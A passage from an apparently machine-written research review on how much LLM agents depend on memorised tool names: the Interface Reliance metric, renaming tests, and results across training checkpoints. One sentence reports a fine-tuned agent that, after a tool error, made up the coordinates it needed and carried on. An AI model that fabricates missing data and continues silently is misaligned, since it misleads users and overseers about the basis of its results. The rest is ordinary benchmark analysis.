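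A PIPE test of Engländer and colleagues' general-only control on AppWorld would have the same problem. Renaming can still be informative if it raises a score. On Mind2Web, a test of website navigation, GPT-4o-mini scored 0 with the original names and 16.5 with synonyms, so the original zero was not due to an inability to do the tasks.

### Which name an agent prefers

Gu and colleagues also measured dependence on names without taking the familiar ones away. They gave each agent both the original name and a synonym for every action, told it that the two were equivalent, and counted how often it used each. If an agent uses original names oₖ times and synonyms sₖ times on task k, its Interface Reliance over K tasks is

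IR = exp{ (1/K) · Σₖ ln[(oₖ + α)/(sₖ + α)] },

where α is a small constant, normally 1, that avoids division by zero. An IR of 1 means no overall preference, and higher values mean a preference for the original names. The researchers ran every test twice, listing the original names first in one and the synonyms first in the other, to cancel any effect of order.

Averaging logarithms keeps a few long runs from dominating the result. Suppose an agent uses a synonym once on one task and the original name 20 times on another. The two ratios are 1/2 and 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but IR is √(0.5 × 21), or about 3.2.

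On SciWorld, IR was between 0.2 and 0.9 for the untuned Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models and between 2.7 and 7.7 after fine-tuning. The highest value, 15.5, came from AgentLM's middle-sized model on AgentBench's ALFWorld. IR also depends on the length of the runs, so this value doesn't mean that the model used the old labels 15 times as often as the new ones. When α = 1, an agent that uses only the old name, n times per task, has an IR of n + 1. The published values for three choices of α (29.8, 15.5 and 8.3) all fit an agent that used only the old labels, about 14 or 15 times per task. An agent that did the same in an environment with two-step tasks would have an IR of 3 when α = 1.

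IR has a similar floor problem, because an agent that makes no recognised calls has oₖ = sₖ = 0 and therefore an IR of exactly 1, the same as an agent with no preference between the old and new names. AgentLM's IR on WebShop was 1.00 for the middle-sized model and 0.93 for the largest, even though both models' performance had collapsed on that task when the old names stopped working. The paper does not report the number of calls, so it is unclear whether these agents used both names equally or hardly used either.

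### Results across training checkpoints

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested how the dependence develops during training. They built a simulated service with 12 tools for looking up information about places in Beijing, such as the location for a telephone number or the distance between two points. The place names were random strings, and the training and test places did not overlap, so an agent could not answer from memory. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning, both on 6,050 examples, and tested checkpoints of each on 880 questions.

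They ran four tests, each altering one tool. In the first three, they replaced the tool's name with a synonym, inserted an extra word or character into it, or replaced it with a random label such as Tool_a2fb. In the fourth, they kept a familiar name but changed the tool's description so that it no longer did the job, and added a tool with a different name that did. The table averages the results for three tools.

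| Accuracy (%) | Unchanged | Synonym | Extra word | Random label | Misleading old name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 29.3 | 27.2 | 29.3 | 22.4 | 20.8 |
| Supervised, 200 steps | 65.6 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 48.6 | 34.7 |
| Supervised, 400 steps | 80.8 | 74.8 | 73.2 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| Supervised, 800 steps | 82.3 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 65.2 | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement, 40 steps | 54.0 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
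| Reinforcement, 160 steps | 81.8 | 80.1 | 80.3 | 74.7 | 66.0 |
| Reinforcement, 280 steps | 91.4 | 90.3 | 90.6 | 86.0 | 68.7 |

Lv and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as training continues. Their figures for supervised fine-tuning mostly don't support this. Accuracy with changed names rose from each checkpoint to the next, and the drop in accuracy from a random label grew from 17 points at step 200 to 23 at step 400, then shrank back to 17. The decline in robustness is clearer for reinforcement learning with misleading names, where the drop grew from 6 to 23 points. Gu and colleagues also found no steady trend when they trained Qwen3-8B for eight epochs. On the database task, the original score rose while scores with new names first fell, then later recovered. On SciWorld, the gap between original and new-name scores persisted throughout.

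A random label reduced the untuned model's accuracy by 24 percent in relative terms, slightly more than the 21 percent reduction for the final supervised model. In percentage points, the supervised model lost more than twice as much. Whether fine-tuning made the agent more dependent on names therefore depends on whether the loss is measured in relative or absolute terms, as is often the case when comparing a low score with a high one.

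Changing one tool at a time understates the effect, because many questions don't need the changed tool. A harder test switched the whole service to medical registration, renaming all 12 tools but keeping the relations between them. The supervised model scored 59.2 percent, the reinforcement-learning model 87.8 percent and the untuned model 26.8 percent. By the same calculation as before, 61 percent of the gain from supervised fine-tuning and 98 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning remained after the switch.

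The supervised model also responded poorly to errors. When a tool failed and the error message named a replacement, the untuned and reinforcement-learning models usually switched at once. On a scale where 1 means an immediate switch, the untuned model scored 0.72 to 1.00 depending on the tool, the reinforcement-learning model 0.99 to 1.00, and the supervised model 0.12 to 0.32. In one run, the supervised model called a tool by its old name, received an error, made up the coordinates it needed and carried on. Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations seems to have weakened the starting model's tendency to adapt.

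Lv and colleagues largely prevented this by changing the training data. When 30 percent of the training examples contained altered names, failed calls or unsolvable tasks, the final model's relative loss on one of the misleading-name tests shrank from 50.4 to 4.1 percent. Supervised fine-tuning therefore does not inevitably make a model depend on names.

Reinforcement learning does not guarantee robustness either. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld with 13 tools, then renamed the tools and merged them into five. Agents whose training harness gave only one-line tool descriptions did well with the original tools but much worse with the merged ones. Agents handled the change better if their harness had richer descriptions and listed the valid tools at every step.

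### Whether interface knowledge is a capability

Gu and colleagues argue that success based on memorised names should not count as genuine agent capability. That is reasonable if the claim is that an agent understands its tools or will work in other software. Tool names and formats often change in practice, so an agent that stops working when "click" becomes "press" has a serious weakness.

The whole gain is useful to someone who will use the agent only in the harness it trained in. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) goes further and treats the trained model and its harness as a pair. Its method adapts a coding agent's tools during reinforcement learning, and removing those tools afterwards lowers the agent's score by up to 7.7 percentage points. Reporting the score without them as the agent's true ability would be as arbitrary as reporting only the score with them.

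To attribute the behaviour, it is more useful to ask what the training data supplied. If the starting model could already do the task and the data taught it only the required names, the data enabled the behaviour. If the data taught both the task and the names, as may have happened with AgentLM on WebShop, a renamed test will hide some of what the model learned. To tell which case explains a low score after renaming, researchers also need the untuned model's scores and a check like the one by Tajdini and colleagues, which restores the skill without new demonstrations of the task.

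In Engländer and colleagues' study, training on terminal tasks improved AppWorld scores by most of the amount that training on AppWorld itself did, so most of that gain can't come from memorising AppWorld's command names. It could still come from familiarity with Terminus. To measure how much does, researchers could rename Terminus's tool and its fields, then test the starting model and the task-trained models with both the original and the renamed versions. The same test could include planted solutions if the agents still reached them after the renaming.
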